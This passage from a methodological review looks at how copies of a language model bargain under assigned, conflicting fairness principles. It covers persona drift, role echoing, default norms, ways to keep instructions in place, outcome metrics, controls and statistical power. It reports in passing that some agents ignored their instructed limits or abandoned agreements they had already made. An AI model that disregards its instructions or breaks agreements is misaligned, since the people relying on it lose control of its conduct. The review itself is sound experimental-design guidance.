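More than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values at the outset, while only 2 to 6 percent drifted later. Under a more lenient standard that also accepted a balanced position as faithful, the share of agents counted as faithful rose to between 37.1 and 52.5 percent, and the share that drifted fell to 2.4 percent or less.

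The study counts two whole conversations of about ten turns each as "the outset", so it can't separate agents that never adopted their values from agents that quickly lost them. An agent that expressed its values in its first message and gave way in its third would probably count as unfaithful from the start. This makes it less clear that checking agents at the beginning is enough. The drift figures may also be too low, because the whole history includes the first two conversations.

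In Simhi and colleagues' work, the copies wrote their first answers before reading anything from their partners. With Ministral and Qwen, more than half of the pairs failed to disagree even in those answers, so much of the problem does seem to arise before any argument. The 80/20 task therefore needs the solo and first-offer checks as well as the private questions. Without the first-offer check, a failed instruction could look like successful persuasion.

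Atif and colleagues' results also support using short, plain instructions. When they removed the background details from 82 personas, the proportion of faithful agents rose to 71 percent for GPT-4o, 68 percent for Gemini and 39 percent for Gemma. Part of the rise may have come from the choice of personas, because this smaller group contained fewer with balanced values, which the models struggled to preserve. A persuasive style of talking multiplied the odds that an agent was unfaithful by 3.3 for Gemini and Gemma and by 5 for GPT-4o, so telling agents to argue as persuasively as possible could weaken the disagreement the researcher wants to study.

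### Drift without an opponent

To measure drift separately from persuasion, a researcher needs a partner that doesn't argue. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD telling a neutral friend about their school day. Each speaker wrote 14 messages, and after every four messages judges rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. In conversations without reminders, the average fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last.

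A fairness principle might last longer, because every offer in a negotiation raises the question of who should get what. Leins and colleagues suggest that task-focused conversations may remind a model of its goals. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and in a benchmark of realistic conversations about tasks. The researcher can test this by pairing A with a scripted partner that repeats its offer and fills the rest of each message with neutral text. Any change in A's view of fairness would then be mostly drift. If A's view changes more with a real egalitarian, the difference is an estimate of how much A gives way to arguments.

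Agents can also slip into their partner's role. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied over 2,500 conversations, mostly between buyers and sellers of cars, hotel rooms and business supplies. In 5 to 70 percent of the sales conversations, depending on the model and the setting, one agent began writing as if it had its partner's role. In one example, a customer started proposing packages as if it worked for the hotel. The first such message came at turn 7.6 on average. The researchers looked for these failures only in conversations that had ended in a completed transaction, so a count of deals would have missed all of them.

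In the 80/20 task, the software might cause A to start arguing B's case in this way, which would look like persuasion. *SPASM* (2026), a study of simulated conversations between personas, found substantial rates of echoing when the program joined all the messages into one history, and the problem disappeared when the program presented the history differently. A researcher should check that each agent can tell its own messages from its partner's before attributing a change of sides to arguments.

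### The pull of the default norm

When agents stop following an instruction, both copies are likely to fall back on the same default norm. One way to see this norm is to let agents choose a principle of justice together without assigning them one. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) did this in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, using language models as participants in a repeat of a well-known experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer.

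The original experiment tested the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Students in groups of five first ranked four principles for distributing income and tried them out individually, with a random draw assigning each student to an income class. Each group then discussed the principles and had to agree unanimously on one, which would determine its members' pay. If a group failed to agree, payments were set at random.

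In the replication, agents took turns speaking and voted by secret ballot. The main comparison used three Gemini 2.5 models, and another test varied the language of the agents' prompts.

| Principle that the group chose | Human groups | Agent groups | English | Mandarin | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest income for the worst-off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
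| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 30 | 27 | 17 |
| Highest average with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 34 | 33 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

The agents chose the same principle in 29 of 33 groups, compared with 23 of 34 for the students. With so few groups, this difference is only borderline statistically significant. Language had a much clearer effect. Spanish-speaking agents failed to agree in 15 of 34 groups, compared with 4 for English and 6 for Mandarin, and they held more varied views before the discussion.

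Deck and colleagues told the agents to act like college students and didn't assign them opposing principles. Their results therefore show how strongly agents can converge on a default norm, but not whether instructions to hold opposing principles would prevent this. The default also depends on the model. In another test, groups using Chinese models chose the highest income for the worst-off in 14 of 33 cases, while groups using American models did so in 4 of 33.

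*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports a similar pull in debates on controversial topics. When two copies of a model discussed a topic without being assigned sides, they settled at a position typical of that model, which was not always neutral. For example, Grok 4.1 tended to support the statement under discussion, while Claude Haiku leaned slightly against it.

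The researchers also assigned opposing sides to agents from different models and gave each agent a questionnaire after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents usually moved towards neutrality, whichever side they were assigned. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose a statement came to support it, while Grok agents stayed strongly supportive throughout. An assigned side may therefore last better when it matches the model's own leaning.

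In the 80/20 task, a default of equal shares would pull the desert-based agent from $80 towards $50 but would not move the egalitarian agent. The researcher should therefore record which agent changes its view in both arrangements of the instructions. If the desert-based agents nearly always adopt equal shares and the egalitarian agents never adopt 80/20, the default norm is a likely cause. It could cause drift or make egalitarian arguments more convincing to the model, and the scripted partner can help to distinguish the two.

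### Keeping the principles in place

The simplest remedy is to repeat the instruction during the conversation. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder, which the software added to the student's context for a single reply. Repeating the full persona slowed the decline in symptoms by 35 to 38 percent, and a two-sentence reminder slowed it by 22 to 27 percent. The most effective method slowed it by 87 percent, using a second model to compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and write a specific correction.

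The benefit of a reminder faded quickly. When the full persona was repeated on a fixed schedule, the symptom score rose slightly in periods with a reminder and fell by about five points in periods without one. This suggests repeating the instruction before every message.

But a reminder can work for reasons unrelated to its content. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, tested a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated a required format. On four other formatting tasks, the exchange raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no more than a placebo with the same structure but no persona. In the 80/20 task, a suitable placebo would be a reminder of the same length that mentions only the total and the number of rounds left. If this placebo preserves the disagreement as well as the full instruction does, the effect does not depend on restating the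 principle.

Other remedies change the model or its messages more directly. Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing to 9 percent by making each agent state its role in every response, but periodically refreshing the agents' identities made the conversations disorderly. *DIAL* (2026) used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. After ten turns of unrelated requests, the model with both steering and a repeated prompt scored 1.62 for how well it expressed an assigned concept, compared with 1.27 with the repeated prompt alone.

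Each remedy also changes what the bargaining results mean:

| Remedy | What the results then show |
|---|---|
| Fewer rounds | How agents bargain before they have had much time to influence each other |
| Repeating the instruction before every message | How agents bargain when something keeps restoring their principles |
| Stating the role in every message | How agents bargain when they keep track of their seats, even if their principles change |
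| Corrections from a second model | How agents bargain under supervision |
| Activation steering | How an altered model bargains, not just one with an instruction |
| Leaving out pairs that stop disagreeing | How the most stubborn pairs bargain |

Tailored corrections preserve a persona best, but they may be the least suitable method for this experiment. If A lowers its demand from $80 to $65 to get a deal, the second model could classify the concession as a loss of principle and tell A to return to $80. The correction would prevent the compromise that the researcher wants to observe. Excluding pairs that stop disagreeing creates a similar bias, because it removes the agents that most readily changed position.

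Repeating the instruction is less intrusive, but it can still make agents stubborn. An agent that reads "You hold the following view of fairness" before every message may take this as a sign that it shouldn't compromise. The researcher can measure the effect by giving the instruction once in half of the conversations and before every message in the other half, for both matched and mixed pairs. If repetition makes mixed pairs fail more often, the researcher can use the private answers to help determine whether fewer agents are changing their view of what is fair, or whether agents who would have kept their view anyway are making fewer concessions.

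## Whether conflicting principles prevent a deal

No published study appears to have measured how often an egalitarian agent and a desert-based agent fail to agree on how to divide a sum of money. Chaki and colleagues came closest with their hospital debates, but they scored the allocations that agents proposed, not whether two agents accepted the same one.

In experiments on small learning agents, a clash between fairness principles could destroy almost all the benefit of cooperating. Language models with opposing aims or personalities have usually reached a deal, but nobody gave them rival principles of fairness.

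### Measuring a settlement

Take a mixed pair in which A, who brought in $80, follows the desert-based principle and B follows the egalitarian one. They have ten rounds. Each round after the first costs each agent $1, which comes out of its share if they reach a deal. In round 4, they agree on $68 for A and $32 for B.

| Measure | How to calculate it | This settlement | A run with no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
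| Rate of agreement | Runs that end in a deal, divided by all runs | Adds one deal | Adds none |
| Rounds to agreement | The round in which the deal closes | 4 | No value |
| Value lost | $100 minus what the two agents take home | $6 | $100 |
| Distance from A's principle | Gap between A's agreed share and $80 | $12 | No value |
| Distance from B's principle | Gap between A's agreed share and $50 | $18 | No value |

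The task includes a fee because without it every deal would distribute the full $100, and the average loss would depend only on how many runs failed. In tasks where some deals create more value than others, a ratio works better. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* divides the agents' joint reward by the largest joint reward they could have earned. That ratio would be 94 percent here.

The two distances add up to $30 for any settlement between the two principles, so they show how much each side conceded. Here A conceded 40 percent of the gap and B 60 percent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, apply a similar idea to cultural disagreements. They fine-tuned agents on survey answers from eight countries, then plotted how far each consensus lay from each side's opening position. When the American and Thai agents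 simply debated, the consensus tended to be nearer the American position, which a count of agreements would not have shown.

Rounds and distances exist only for runs that end in a deal, so their averages can mislead. If the most stubborn pairs fail to agree, the averages describe only the more accommodating pairs. They can also rest on very few cases. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, report the average price a broker got from one type of carrier, although only 2 of the 45 negotiations succeeded.

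The definition of failure also matters. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025), models with various personas haggled over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. The study recorded a draw in 5.53 percent of 1,737 games, but a draw could mean either that the talks had failed or that the two sides had settled on exactly 50, which divides the gains equally. Altruistic sellers drew in 20 of 250 games and competitive sellers in 9 of 249. The altruists may have split the difference more often, so we can't conclude from these counts that altruism prevents deals.

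Agents can also agree often and still make poor deals. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a study of simulated commerce, reports that Claude came close to the largest possible joint gain 21.2 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 14.5 percent. Each model reached deals that were both close to that maximum and reasonably balanced only about 8 percent of the time.

### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested conflicting norms directly, using agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. These agents were not language models and could not argue or make offers in words.

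One kind of agent learned a cooperative strategy that maximised a welfare function chosen by the researchers. It also learned to punish, and did so when it judged that the other player had stopped cooperating. Some of these agents maximised the total payoff, while others maximised the total minus a penalty for unequal earnings, which made them roughly egalitarian.

The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with a single obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the pairs usually cooperated. In bargaining problems, pairs with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different welfare functions did much worse.

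The more complicated bargaining problem uses a grid where two coins appear at a time. The players can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together. Each disagreement coin has a colour, and only the player of that colour can collect it. Always collecting the cooperation coin produces the largest total payoff but benefits one player more. Under an inequality-averse norm, the disadvantaged player can therefore take a disagreement coin occasionally without punishment.

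To score a pair without favouring either norm, Stastny and colleagues calculated

score = the larger, over both welfare functions w, of [w(outcome) − w(failure)] / [w(best) − w(failure)]

A score of 1 means that the outcome is the best possible under at least one of the norms, and 0 means that cooperation failed. The Bach and Stravinsky game illustrates the formula, with the total payoff and the smaller payoff as the two welfare functions. If both players choose Bach, their total is 5, the highest possible, so they score 1 even though the smaller payoff is only half its maximum. A coin toss scores 0.9 because it achieves 4.5 of 5 on the total, which is a higher fraction than the 1.5 of 2 it achieves on the smaller payoff.

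The average scores in the coin game were as follows, with one player's norm in the rows and the other's in the columns:

| | Largest total | Less inequality | Able to use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Largest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Able to use either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Matched pairs scored 0.82 and 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement but 0.92 when the players swapped norms. The likely reason is the same as in the 80/20 task, where one mixed pair claims $130 and the other $70. If the disadvantaged player is inequality-averse, it takes disagreement coins, which its partner regards as cheating and punishes. If the norms are swapped, the disadvantaged player never takes the coins, even though its partner would have allowed it, so there is no conflict. Averaging the two mixed pairs would give 0.52 and hide that almost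 all the damage occurs in one of them.

The last row and column show agents that could change norms. Each starts with one welfare function and checks whether an unexpected move fits another one on its list. If so, it picks again from the list instead of punishing. In the arrangement that scored 0.12, letting the inequality-averse player change norms raised the score to 0.69, and letting the other player do so raised it to 0.91. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two players' lists shared no welfare function.

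However, an agent that accepts either norm follows the inequality-averse one when its partner accepts nothing else. In the 80/20 task, a desert-based A willing to adopt B's principle would get $50 with an egalitarian B unwilling to adopt A's. Stastny and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between cooperating reliably and avoiding exploitation.

These results show that a conflict of norms alone can ruin cooperation, but the experiment made failure more likely than a conversation would. The agents could not explain that they were following a different norm. In the coin game, they mistook disagreement for cheating. In the concert game, they noticed nothing wrong and had no way to adjust. Two language models dividing $100 can discuss their principles and settle on any amount between the ones they each favor.

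### What the language model studies varied

Among the language model studies, *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) has the most similar design. It gave opposing personas to two copies of one model but, like the other studies in this table, did not set egalitarian agents against desert-based ones.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
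| Anantaprayoon and colleagues | Opposing personas, such as lowest cost against highest quality | Aims and working styles |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Carriers' bargaining styles, from cooperative to unyielding | Toughness |
| Jeon and colleagues | Personas such as competitive, cunning and altruistic | Toughness and temperament |
| *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* | How much players valued other players' payoffs | Self-regard |
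| *Sharing the Road* | Fairness-oriented or aggressive objectives | Fairness against toughness |
| *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* | Private projects that needed shared resources | Interests |

*Sharing the Road* comes closest to varying a fairness principle, but it pairs an agent that cares about fairness with one that doesn't, rather than two agents that disagree about what fairness requires.

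### Opposing personas that usually agree

Anantaprayoon and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of personas for copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and had each pair discuss practical and moral dilemmas for up to seven turns. After each turn, they used GPT-4o-mini to judge from the latest messages whether the two copies had agreed on a specific plan.

The researchers then trained the model on these conversations. A judge scored each agreed plan, and conversations that ended without agreement scored zero. On test problems, the agreement rate rose from about 91 percent before training to about 97 percent afterwards, and the average time to agreement fell from 2.3 to 1.9 rounds. Even the pair that agreed least often, a persona that wanted perfect order and one that wanted some chaos, reached agreement 82.5 percent of the time.

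The design favoured agreement in three ways. First, the prompts instructed each agent to consider the other's objective as well as its own, and to seek a solution that increased both sides' ability to act. Second, the judge could declare an agreement while minor details were still unsettled. Third, the dilemmas often allowed a plan that satisfied both personas. In one, a therapist learns that a client committed a crime for which someone else is in prison. One agent's objective is to protect the client's confidentiality, and the other's is to get justice for the prisoner. They agree to encourage the client to confess.

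No such plan exists for a fixed sum of money. The agents can't split $100 so that A gets $80 and B gets $50, so at least one of them must accept less than its principle recommends. The 91 percent figure therefore shows that opposing instructions don't stop this model from finding common ground, but it is weak evidence of what happens when the two principles can't both be satisfied.

Short turn limits can also prevent a deal. Anantaprayoon and colleagues found that limits below seven turns caused substantially more failures. A researcher running the 80/20 task should record how many pairs have agreed by each round, because the failure rate depends on when the conversations end. Anantaprayoon and colleagues also warn that a quick agreement may be a premature compromise rather than a better solution.

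### Hardliners that give in

Agents told to be stubborn may still agree more often than their instructions suggest. Nguyen and colleagues had a broker negotiate freight prices with five types of carrier. The broker followed a formula, while the carriers were either simple programs or copies of a 20-billion-parameter language model instructed to play the same types.

| Carrier | Agreement with programmed carriers | Agreement with prompted carriers |
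|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Tit-for-tat, matching the broker's concessions | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Deadline exploiter, conceding only near the end | 100.0% | 71.6% |
| Anchoring, starting very high and conceding slowly | 24.4% | 63.0% |
| Hardliner | 4.4% | 52.9% |

The gap for hardliners is large, but the programmed version had almost no chance of a deal. It walked away in round 8 unless the broker had offered a price at least 60 percent of the way from the lowest to the highest possible price. The broker's formula never made an offer above its target, which was normally at 50 percent, so an offer could reach 60 percent only if a price update during the talks raised the target. In a larger test, programmed hardliners also agreed in only 4.6 percent of 4,200 negotiations, so the small sample alone does not explain their low agreement rate.

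The prompted hardliners had instructions to walk away in round 8 too, but Nguyen and colleagues suggest that they sometimes ignored such limits. They opened at 90 percent of the price range but sold, on average, at only about 34 percent. However, their instructions allowed larger concessions in later rounds, so they weren't exact copies of the programs. The deadline exploiters differed in the opposite direction, so prompting doesn't always make an agent easier to deal with.

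If a version of the 80/20 task adds "Never accept less than your fair share" to the instructions, no deal is possible when both agents obey. Any deal therefore means that at least one agent broke its instruction, so the agreement rate measures disobedience.

Other studies show that prompts can make language models refuse. For example, in the Mars colony game in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, the more self-regarding players rejected more trades. All five players were copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, and competed for points while keeping the colony running. A rejected trade didn't end the game, so players lost less by refusing than they would from a failed deal in the 80/20 task. The most self-regarding player averaged 10 points and the most altruistic one 4. But when the researchers included even more self-regarding players, the average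 score often fell, probably because the colony collapsed more often and a collapse wiped out everyone's points.

In *Sharing the Road*, agents bargaining over road space usually failed to agree. When both sides had aggressive objectives, they agreed in 6.67 percent of trials if automated and human-driven traffic were equally dense, and in 35 percent if they were not. As in the coin game, the effect of a norm depended on who held it. When only one side had a fairness-oriented objective, the agreement rate differed by 28.89 percentage points depending on which side it was. These results come from only 135 trials in total.

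### Equal splits that hide a conflict

A pair can also reach a deal without addressing its disagreement. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents exchange up to five messages each and then separately order materials from a shared stock. Each has private projects that need different materials. If their orders exceed the stock, neither gets any reward, just as incompatible demands leave A and B with nothing.

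The agents asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 percent of 2,880 rounds. In 48.8 percent of those rounds, or 6.1 percent of the total, their combined earnings were lower than they could have been. The researchers had not assigned any fairness principle, so equal division was the models' default.

In one pairing, GPT-5 Mini with Qwen 3.5 Flash, costly equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 percent of rounds when the researchers showed both agents all the projects before they talked. This fits the researchers' view that equal splits are a shortcut. The 80/20 task gives both agents the full record of contributions, which removes some of the uncertainty that leads to this shortcut but doesn't change a model's habit of considering equal shares fair.

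Such a habit could make a conflict of principles very hard to detect. If A holds a desert-based principle but accepts $50 in the first round, the pair scores perfectly on agreement, delay and value lost. The conflict shows up only in the distance between the settlement and each agent's principle, which is $30 for A and zero for B.

Swapping the instructions provides more evidence. If an egalitarian A and a desert-based B also settle on $50 each, B receives $30 more than it considers fair. The terms would then be the same whichever agent holds which principle, which would suggest a shared default. Many settlements at $65 in the original arrangement would instead suggest a habit of splitting the difference, because $65 is halfway between the amounts the two principles prescribe.

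Agents can also agree in conversation and then break the agreement. In the same study, orders exceeded the stock in 15.7 percent of rounds, and in 41.7 percent of those rounds a judge model found that an agent had abandoned an earlier agreement. In the 80/20 task, the software should therefore count a deal only when one agent formally accepts a specific division that the other has proposed.

### What to expect from the 80/20 task

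The learning agents provide better evidence on conflicting principles, but the language models better show how such agents negotiate, which probably matters more for the plain version of the task. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while programmed agents that tried to maximise their gains often refused. The 52-word instructions also leave each agent free to accept any division.

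Most mixed pairs will therefore probably reach a deal. The conflict will probably show up in longer talks and in how far each settlement lies from the two principles. This is a guess based on related tasks, and the traffic study shows that some objectives can make language models fail most of the time.

The experiment should have enough runs to detect a small difference in agreement rates. If 95 percent of matched pairs and 60 percent of mixed pairs agreed, about 20 runs of each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the rates were 97 and 91 percent, the researcher would need about 240 runs of each for the same chance at the same significance level. A pilot with 20 runs of each kind could easily miss a real effect on the rate of agreement.

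## Ruling out other causes of a failed deal

Suppose a researcher runs the 80/20 task many times, and 30 percent of the pairs that claim $130 between them fail to agree. Conflicting principles are the obvious explanation, but the agents might also have failed because they were greedy, something in the wording made them stubborn, or they lost track of the rounds.

Two copies of one model have the same skill, knowledge and attitude to risk, so a gap in any of these can't cause a deal to fail. But the copies can differ in anything outside the weights, including their instructions, their roles in the negotiation, who speaks first and what each is told about the other side.

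What agents know can greatly affect the outcome of bargaining. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, had copies of ten recent models bargain over the price of a single item. They scored each outcome from 0 for no deal to 1 for a deal that split the gains equally. When copies of Grok 4.7 knew only that a profitable price existed, they averaged 0.71 in six-message talks. When each copy also knew the other's exact cost or value, the average fell to 0.17. The same change raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83. The 80/20 task should therefore give both copies the same facts in every pairing.

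### Comparing the four pairings

The table gives invented failure rates for the four pairings of principles.

| Pair | A's principle | B's principle | Sum of claims | Talks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, desert-based | Desert-based | Desert-based | $100 | 4% |
| Matched, egalitarian | Egalitarian | Egalitarian | $100 | 6% |
| Conflicting | Desert-based | Egalitarian | $130 | 30% |
| Swapped | Egalitarian | Desert-based | $70 | 5% |

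The matched pairs fail 5 percent of the time on average, although their principles never clash. The effect of the conflict is therefore

30 − (4 + 6) / 2 = 25 percentage points

Averaging both mixed pairs together gives a failure rate of 17.5 percent and an effect of only 12.5 points. This hides half of the effect, because the swapped pairs disagree about fairness but make demands that fit within the $100.

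The matched pairs also show whether either instruction causes deals to fail by itself. If the desert-based text made A refuse deals whatever B believed, the matched desert-based pairs would fail often too, but they fail only 4 percent of the time. The same reasoning applies to the egalitarian text's effect on B, since the matched egalitarian pairs fail only 6 percent of the time.

So the cause has to be something that occurs only in the conflicting pair. It could be the incompatible principles, but that pair is also the only one in which each agent holds the principle that gives it more, and the only one that has to find a compromise.

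### Self-interest that matches the principle

Swapping the instructions can show that greed doesn't explain the agents' opening claims, but it doesn't rule out self-interest in the conflicting pair. An agent might state its principle honestly in either role and still defend it for longer when it stands to gain. This wouldn't show up in the swapped pair, because an agent has little reason to argue when its partner offers it more than it asked for.

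To remove self-interest, the two agents can negotiate over how to divide $100 between two other people: C, who brought in $80, and D, who brought in $20. One agent argues for 80/20 and the other for 50/50, and neither gets any of the money. If these pairs still fail to agree about 30 percent of the time, self-interest isn't needed to explain the failures.

The researcher can also keep the demands but remove the principles. In this "target pair", the prompts tell A to try to get $80 and B to try to get $50, without mentioning fairness. If target pairs fail 28 percent of the time, the incompatible amounts account for nearly all of the failures, and the principles add only 2 percentage points. If target pairs fail 12 percent of the time, the principles add 18 points, perhaps because the agents give up a dollar target more easily than a principle. The researcher can't distinguish these two cases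 using the four pairings alone.

### Toughness carried by the wording

The few words that differ between the two 52-word instructions may affect how hard an agent bargains. "Proportional", for example, might suggest a commercial setting, where people haggle.

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found side effects of this kind in 13 models. When the researchers changed only a simulated user's attitude to risk, the models also changed unrelated choices, such as the colour of a phone case. Telling five of the models that the user had no preference on the unrelated trait being tested, such as colour, still left noticeable shifts in 38 to 76 percent of the test scenarios, depending on the model. Stating a definite preference cut that share to 4 percent or less.

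Colour could affect the models' decisions even when they correctly reported having no colour preference. In a simulated investment task, putting colour labels on the brochures changed the measured effect of risk attitude by 25.5 percentage points. An agent that passes a manipulation check on its fairness principle may therefore also have acquired a bargaining style.

Adding "You have no particular bargaining style" to both instructions may not help much, judging by these results. A specific style, such as "Lower your demand by $2 in each round", would probably work better, but it would dictate the concessions the researcher wants to observe.

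A placebo principle is a better control. It has the form of a fairness principle but no bearing on who gets what:

> You hold the following view of fairness. A fair division gives each party a share in whole dollars, whatever amount each party brought in.

The researcher can add this placebo text to the target pair's instructions. If target pairs fail to reach a deal 12 percent of the time without the placebo and 30 percent with it, talk of fairness makes the agents less likely to agree, whatever the principle recommends. If the rate stays at 12 percent, the content of the real principles matters.

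*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) included a placebo in its test of simulated financial agents. At every step, the software repeated either the agent's investment mandate or a legal notice of the same length in the same position. On a measure of how likely Claude Sonnet 4.6 was to show its intended persona, the model scored 66.5 percent with no repetition, 62.7 percent with the notice and 87.3 percent with the mandate. So the mandate's wording raised the score, while extra text alone did not. When the researchers pooled three personas, however, the mandate seemed to have no effect on trading, because it had pushed different personas in opposite directions.

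### Wording and the surrounding system prompt

A single pair of instructions could also produce an unusual result by chance. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested four paraphrases of each of three instructions that make coding agents reason for longer, such as a request to consider multiple approaches. Every paraphrase increased reasoning in all three models tested, while control texts of the same length left it almost unchanged. But the size of the increase depended on the phrasing: a concise request for multiple approaches tripled reasoning, and a wordy one multiplied it by 6.7. A test of only one phrasing would have found the right direction, but its estimate of the size could have been off by a factor of two.

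The rest of the system prompt matters too. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Benevolent Dictators?* using a method they call LLM-ABS ("LLM agent behavior study"). They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum, usually $10 in this study, and the other has no say.

Eight models played under eight system prompts. One prompt was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four came from real products (DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini). For each combination of model and prompt, the researchers wrote the task in ten neutral ways and ran each version ten times, which gave up to 100 answers.

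| System prompt | Reported effect on the split |
|---|---|
| Short and neutral | Little change, with few exceptions, such as Mixtral |
| DeepSeek's | Four of the eight models became markedly more generous (DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama) |
| Grok's | Three became substantially more generous (Gemini, GPT and Llama) |
| Claude's | No significant change |

Most models centred on an equal split under every prompt, whereas people in dictator games give away about 28 percent on average. Small changes to the task also affected some models. Gemini, for instance, gave away far more when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

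Einwiller and colleagues show the shifts in charts but don't state how large they are. They also contradict themselves by listing Llama both among the models that became more generous and among those that hardly changed, and by describing DeepSeek as staying close to 50/50 in all settings. All eight models are now old. The study is therefore good evidence that a product's system prompt can change how a model divides money, but weak evidence of how much.

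*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) also found that most models prefer equal splits in such games. Changes in framing, such as hiding the social context, led the models to keep more money, while personas had less effect. So a fairness instruction may have less influence than the text around it.

In the 80/20 task, the researcher should give both agents the same surrounding system prompt and repeat the whole comparison with several such prompts. A prompt that makes both agents generous could lower the conflicting pair's failure rate from 30 percent to 10 percent without changing what either agent considers fair.

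### Why repeated runs are not enough

The earlier estimate that a researcher might need 240 runs of each kind of pair assumed that the runs were independent. If all 240 use the same wording, they accurately measure how often that wording leads to failure, but they provide little evidence about how often another statement of the same principle would. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes a similar point about psychology experiments. Repeated answers to one prompt may be independent samples of the model's responses to that prompt, but they are not like answers from different people.

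Statisticians can estimate how much information is lost. If each wording has m runs, and ρ measures how similar runs with the same wording are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then

effective number of runs = total runs / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, illustrates the loss. It collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts and found a ρ of 0.171. The responses carried only about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, so the published margins of error were less than half as wide as they should have been.

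For the 80/20 task, suppose ρ is 0.1:

| Wordings | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 240 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 240 | 35 |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 126 |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 240 |

The loss is smaller if the researcher uses every wording in all four pairings. A wording that makes all agents a little stubborn then raises all four failure rates, and subtracting the rates removes most of its influence. The researcher can calculate the effect for each of 24 wordings, average the results and base the margin of error on how much they vary. If one wording gives an effect of 28 points and another gives 9, ten more runs of each won't show which effect is typical.

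Paraphrases are not enough either if they all describe the same $100 and the same 80/20 record. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a test prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit in its statistics. By that standard, 24 paraphrases of a single bargaining problem are one unit. A study of conflicting principles should also vary the sum, the contributions and the setting, for example a shop, a research grant and a shared harvest.

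*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests a statistical model that treats the scenarios as a sample from a larger set. It can estimate how much of the variation comes from the scenarios and how much from chance differences between runs. Language models are harder to sample because there are only a few leading ones, so it makes more sense to report the effect for each than to average them.

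### Who speaks first

The first speaker often had an advantage in the studies that tested for one. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) reports that the agent that opened a debate won more often than chance, whichever side it argued. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), agents haggled over a camera, and the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer.

Copies of one model may be especially prone to this. In *NomicLaw* (2025), where agents propose laws and vote on them, the rule proposed in the first round won in 25 percent of runs when all the agents used the same model and in 12 percent when the models were mixed.

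Speaking first doesn't always give an agent an advantage. *CalBench* (2026) had agents schedule meetings without revealing too much about their calendars. The first speaker gave away more private information than the others, but the meetings were no more inconvenient for it than for them.

If A always opens the 80/20 talks, its claim of $80 could anchor the conversation, and the researcher couldn't separate the effect of A's principle from that of speaking first. A should therefore open half of the talks in each pairing. This also balances which agent makes the final offer. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining task, for example, the last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that opened also made the last offer.

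The researcher should report the failure rate separately for each opening order. A failure rate of 30 percent could be an average of 45 percent when A opens and 15 percent when B opens, which would suggest that the conflict leads to failed deals mainly when the larger demand comes first.

Labels can have a similar effect. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), nearly all models got better final terms as sellers than as buyers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had learned that sellers ask for a lot or whether the task's price limits favoured sellers. Neutral names like A and B avoid the problem, and the letters can be swapped in half of the runs in case models treat "A" as more important. Saponara and colleagues found signs that even the order of options in a questionnaire affects models' choices, so the options in the private questions about fairness also need to be reordered between runs.

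### Poor arithmetic or strategy

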